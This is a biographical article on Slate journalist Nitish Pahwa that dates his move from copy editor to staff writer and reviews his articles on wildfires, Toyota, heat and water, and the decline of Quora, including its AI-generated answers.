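# Nitish Pahwa: career at Slate and the path to writing about technology and AI

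## Education and jobs: what the biographical notes say

Nitish Pahwa is a staff writer at Slate, an American online magazine where he was previously a copy editor. He writes about business and technology, often about artificial intelligence.

A copy editor works on other people's articles. The Dow Jones News Fund's *Multiplatform Editing* describes the job to students applying for newsroom internships as checking text for accuracy, completeness, tone and style, writing headlines, and catching whatever everyone else missed before publication. A staff writer reports and writes articles published under their own name.

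An older version of Slate's staff page, *Who We Are*, lists Pahwa as a copy editor and a graduate of Michigan State University. A newer version, which another website had copied by March 2026, lists him as a staff writer and gives the same university.

The older page is undated, and the year 2001 in its web address is misleading. The entry for Charlie Kammerer, listed as Slate's president, gives 2017 as the year he joined, so the text dates from 2017 or later. It also describes the Slate editor Dan Kois as still writing *How to Be a Family*, a memoir that came out in 2019 and that WPR's *Dan Kois* lists among his finished books.

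Wording like that can go out of date, though. The March 2026 copy still calls the podcast *What Next* "new", just as the older page does. Jared Hohlt's absence from the older page is better evidence of its date. Slate named him its editor in March 2019, according to Wikipedia's *Jared Hohlt*, and the page lists a chief executive, an executive editor and a deputy editor, but neither Hohlt nor an editor in chief. The page most likely predates his arrival, which would put Pahwa on the copy desk by about March 2019, and perhaps as early as 2017.

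He probably stayed on Slate's copy desk into 2020 at least. His author page on the Canadian news site National Observer, *Nitish Pahwa*, has the note "Copy editor with Slate" above four undated articles. One of them, on the environmental cost of a conflict between India and China, fits the border fighting of mid-2020. If that was his first article for the site, the note dates from then or later. It doesn't show when he left the copy desk, because a news site has little reason to update a line about an outside contributor, and the note could easily have stayed up after he changed jobs. It does suggest that he was already publishing under his own name while working as a copy editor.

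His next known title was associate writer, which is on neither staff page but appears in the guest credits of *What Next: TBD*, Slate's technology podcast. In Slate's *What Next* episode list, he is an "associate writer on business and tech" and the guest for an episode about Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Truth Social had gone public the week before, so the episode dates from around the start of April 2024. He had left the copy desk by then, but he could have moved at almost any point in the preceding three or four years.

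Slate seems to have promoted Pahwa from associate writer to staff writer between August 2024 and January 2025. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Slate Technology* lists him as an associate writer on 16 August 2024, when he discussed Elon Musk's use of the social network X. Slate's *Bonus* episode on the technology executives at Trump's second inauguration, which My Podcast Data dates to 24 January 2025, credits him as "staff writer for business and tech".

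The podcast credit "associate writer" is probably accurate, because it would be an odd phrase to use for someone who didn't hold that rank, and it appears in two episodes more than four months apart. Podcast credits are still weaker evidence than personnel records, since the producers sometimes describe a guest's subject instead of giving an exact title. In March 2024, for example, they introduced Mark Joseph Stern as "Slate writer on courts and the law".

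The credits also give his beat, which his staff-page entry leaves out. Slate's *The Discourse* episode on the TikTok ban still credits him as "staff writer for business and tech." The episode is undated but describes events of September 2025.

Slate's business and technology editors changed during this period. *How to Pitch Slate* (Slate, 2025), a guide for freelance writers from about February 2025, lists Katie Krzaczek for business and Tony Ho Tran for technology. The newer staff page lists Tran as a senior editor for both and does not list Krzaczek, so it is probably later than the guide. Slate does not state who edits Pahwa.

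Pahwa has also written for the New York Times. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists his article of 6 August 2024, "A Reporter Who Risked and Lost Her Life in Modi's India", in its notes to a podcast episode about the murdered Indian journalist Gauri Lankesh. He was an associate writer at Slate at the time.

His field of study, his year of graduation, any work before Slate and the exact dates of his hiring and promotions are undocumented, as is any account of his career in his own words. He may have had earlier jobs that Slate didn't list, since its biographies vary in detail. On the older page, the entries for the other two copy editors, Vicky Gan and Dawnthea Price, include previous employers, while the entry for the deputy editor, Lowen Liu, gives only a job title.

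## Subjects over time: what his articles show

Most of Pahwa's known articles from 2020 to 2023 are about climate change and energy. AI first appears in early 2024, in an article about the decline of the question-and-answer website Quora. The table lists the articles with a confirmed byline. Several headlines come from republished versions, so Slate's original headlines may differ.

| Date | Headline | Subject | Is AI central? |
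|---|---|---|---|
| Probably mid-2020 | India-China conflict is bad for the planet | Environmental cost of a war or border conflict | No |
| August 2021 | U.S. Forest Service puts a hard stop on controlled burns for wildfire control | Wildfire policy | No |
| Late 2021 or early 2022 | Unknown | The cryptocurrency industry's climate pact | No |
| January 2023 | Why Toyota spent years behaving like electric cars were the enemy | Toyota's products and lobbying | No |
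| June 2023 | Americans are losing their access to water at the worst possible moment | Heat and drinking water | No |
| By early February 2024 | Why Quora Isn't Useful Anymore | Decline of an online platform | Partly |
| 6 August 2024 | A Reporter Who Risked and Lost Her Life in Modi's India | The murdered journalist Gauri Lankesh | No |
| By 30 March 2025 | Unknown | Related to climate change | Unknown |

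The list leans towards climate partly because other outlets republished his climate articles. Pahwa wrote at least four of the first five articles for Slate, and other outlets then republished them. National Observer and the American environmental magazine Grist did so through Climate Desk, a collaboration between news organisations that covers only climate change, so they had no reason to republish anything he wrote for Slate on other subjects in those years. An index of only AI articles would have the opposite bias. It could show that he wrote about AI repeatedly, but not how much of his work was about AI.

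### Climate and energy

The article on India and China is probably the earliest. It comes last in National Observer's list of his articles, which seems to run from newest to oldest, and that fits a date of mid-2020. According to its summary there, a war between the two nuclear-armed countries would be devastating for India and potentially the whole world, and even a smaller conflict could do serious environmental damage.

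In an August 2021 Slate article, Pahwa criticised the US Forest Service for suspending controlled burns, which crews set to clear brush that could feed larger fires. The agency had ordered its staff to put out every fire as quickly as possible while the huge Dixie Fire burned in California. Pahwa acknowledged that the order was temporary and that years of budget cuts had left the agency in a terrible position, but he thought even a short pause would make its job harder in later years.

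Part of his case is historical. In the early 20th century the Forest Service tried to put out all fires, including those on land that Indigenous Americans had looked after with occasional burns. By the 1960s federal agencies saw that sequoias, which depend on fire, were declining and that wildfires were affecting more land. So the Forest Service went back to controlled burning.

The rest of the case comes largely from Pahwa's interview with Stephen Pyne, a wildfire expert and emeritus professor at Arizona State University. Pyne told him only 2 to 3 per cent of controlled fires escape, and water-dropping aircraft are effective only in a fire's early stages. He blamed the Forest Service for failing to explain its methods to the public. Pahwa also gave the opposing view. A spokesperson for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said there were no "good fires" in such atrocious conditions. Pyne's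 figure doesn't settle that disagreement, because it seems to be a general rate and Newsom's office was worried about lighting fires in the middle of an extreme season.

The article belonged to Future Tense, a partnership between Slate, Arizona State University and the think tank New America that covers emerging technologies and public policy. So Pahwa was already contributing to Slate's technology coverage in 2021, though this article was about forests.

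His cryptocurrency article deals directly with the technology industry. It is about the Crypto Climate Accord, a private-sector plan to run the cryptocurrency industry on renewable energy by the 2025 UN climate conference and reach net-zero emissions by 2040. To show why the industry needed such a plan, Pahwa cited a 2019 study in *Joule* with a low estimate of 22 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions from Bitcoin's electricity use in the previous year.

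The accord dates from April 2021, which Pahwa calls "last April", so he probably wrote the article in late 2021 or early 2022. Grist's *Articles by Nitish Pahwa* describes him as a copy editor, which suggests he was still on the copy desk then.

The Toyota article is longer and angrier. Pahwa argued in Slate in January 2023 that the company had fallen behind on electric cars because of deliberate decisions by its leaders, and had then tried to hold back everyone else. Toyota had been ahead of most carmakers with the Prius hybrid, introduced in 1997, but it did not mass-market a fully electric car until 2020, and at first sold that car only in China. In 2022, Americans bought about 800,000 electric vehicles, of which only a couple of hundred were the bZ4x, Toyota's first electric model for the world market.

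Most of the article is about lobbying. In 2019 Toyota sided with the Trump administration in a lawsuit over California's emissions standards, then withdrew once Joe Biden was president. As chair of Japan's car industry association, Toyota's head, Akio Toyoda, persuaded Japanese lawmakers to treat hybrids and fully electric cars equally in their incentives. Toyota also threatened to stop manufacturing in the United Kingdom over a law that would phase out hybrids as well as petrol cars, but later backed down. Pahwa's best point is that Toyota's executives often said their customers had little demand for electric cars, when their own speeches and lobbying were partly responsible for that.

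Some of his evidence is weaker. The only source for the story that Toyota gave Japanese schools pamphlets about eco-friendly cars that didn't mention electric ones is an anonymous parent writing for the news site Electrek. Pahwa also describes how Senator Joe Manchin removed a bonus for union-made electric cars from a US tax credit. Toyota had opposed the bonus and has a non-union plant in Manchin's state, West Virginia. This suggests a connection, but Pahwa doesn't show that the company influenced Manchin.

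Near the end, he gave Toyota some credit for investing billions in battery plants, recycling old batteries and hiring engineers for electric vehicles. He thought the company might be changing course, but suspected that these efforts could be greenwashing. The article contains no interviews of his own and draws on public statements, other outlets' reporting and a 2021 report by the think tank InfluenceMap, which named Toyota as one of the five most influential corporations obstructing climate action.

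Pahwa used the same method in June 2023, during a long heat wave in the American South. In Slate's *America's Dry Heat*, which National Observer lists under a different headline, he argued that the press was paying plenty of attention to electricity supplies but far less to water. Some governments were making water harder to get. Texas had just passed a law cancelling local rules that gave construction workers a ten-minute break for water and shade every four hours. The Supreme Court had ruled that the federal government did not have to secure water infrastructure for the Navajo Nation, where about half of residents lack reliable plumbing. In Texas prisons, inmates were often drinking dirty toilet water and using it to cool themselves.

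Pahwa's example of Eugene Gates Jr., a postal worker who died of heat illness on his route in Dallas, doesn't support his claim that the consequences of the Texas law were already apparent. The law had not taken effect, and the Dallas rule it would cancel was for construction workers. Gates's death shows how dangerous outdoor work was in that heat, but not what effect the repeal would have.

In the same article, Pahwa noted that Arizona was set to build battery and chip factories, which use a lot of water, but he did not mention AI.

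### Quora and the arrival of AI

Quora began with the hope that experts would answer other people's questions. In *Why Quora Isn’t Useful Anymore*, Pahwa wrote that by early 2024 the site hosted an "avalanche of meaningless, repetitive sludge", some of it hateful and some AI-generated.

Much of his explanation has nothing to do with AI. An anonymous "former Quoran" told him that the site had begun shortening questions, supposedly to make them more visible on Google, and that this made it hard to ask anything complicated. Quora started running advertisements in 2016, and some of its most prominent contributors, whom it called Top Writers, suggested that it share the revenue. The company responded with a partner programme. Williams, a Top Writer who joined it, told Pahwa that the aim was to come up with questions that would attract more views. Good answers earned nothing extra.

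Quora also had money problems. Slashdot's *Is AI Hastening the Demise of Quora?*, a summary of the article from 4 February 2024, reports that competition with Facebook and Google for advertising forced Quora to cut its support and moderation teams. Quora automated its moderation, which did not help, and bots reposted questions from Reddit.

Generative AI then made things worse. Quora put machine-written answers on some of its question pages and indicated that it might train AI on users' answers. It also offered AI-generated pictures to go with answers, though Pahwa thought the pictures made little sense. In his account, Quora had already spent years chasing search traffic before it added AI. AI has a bigger part in Slashdot's headline than in his account.

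These are his clearest documented opinions on AI, but they are narrow. He thought Quora's use of AI was making a bad website worse, which doesn't show what he thinks of AI companies in general, whether he considers the technology overhyped, or how seriously he takes its larger risks.

### After Quora

Pahwa kept covering his older subjects alongside technology. His podcast appearances in 2024 and 2025 were about technology companies and their owners, but his New York Times article was about India again, and Climate Desk lists a Slate article by him dated 30 March 2025, when business and technology were already his beat.

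Four later articles may also be his, but their bylines are unconfirmed. They are about politicians' conduct over the TikTok ban (January 2025), AI advertising at the Super Bowl (February 2026), Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI (May 2026) and Elon Musk's "trillion-dollar week" (June 2026). If he wrote the ones on the Super Bowl and the encyclical, AI was his main subject at least twice within about four months. Without them, the only evidence that he often writes about AI is one article that is partly about it.

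The subjects would suit him, but other people at Slate write about them too. In September 2020, for instance, Saluja (2020) asked in *Behind the rise of viral earworms on TikTok* why so much of the music on the app sounds alike.

It also isn't safe to guess Pahwa's opinion from his choice of subject. His view of the Pope's encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is undocumented, and others responded to it in different ways. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compared it to what Pope Francis had done for climate change. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, was glad that the Pope had chosen the subject, but thought the Pope was aware of "many (albeit not all)" of the risks.
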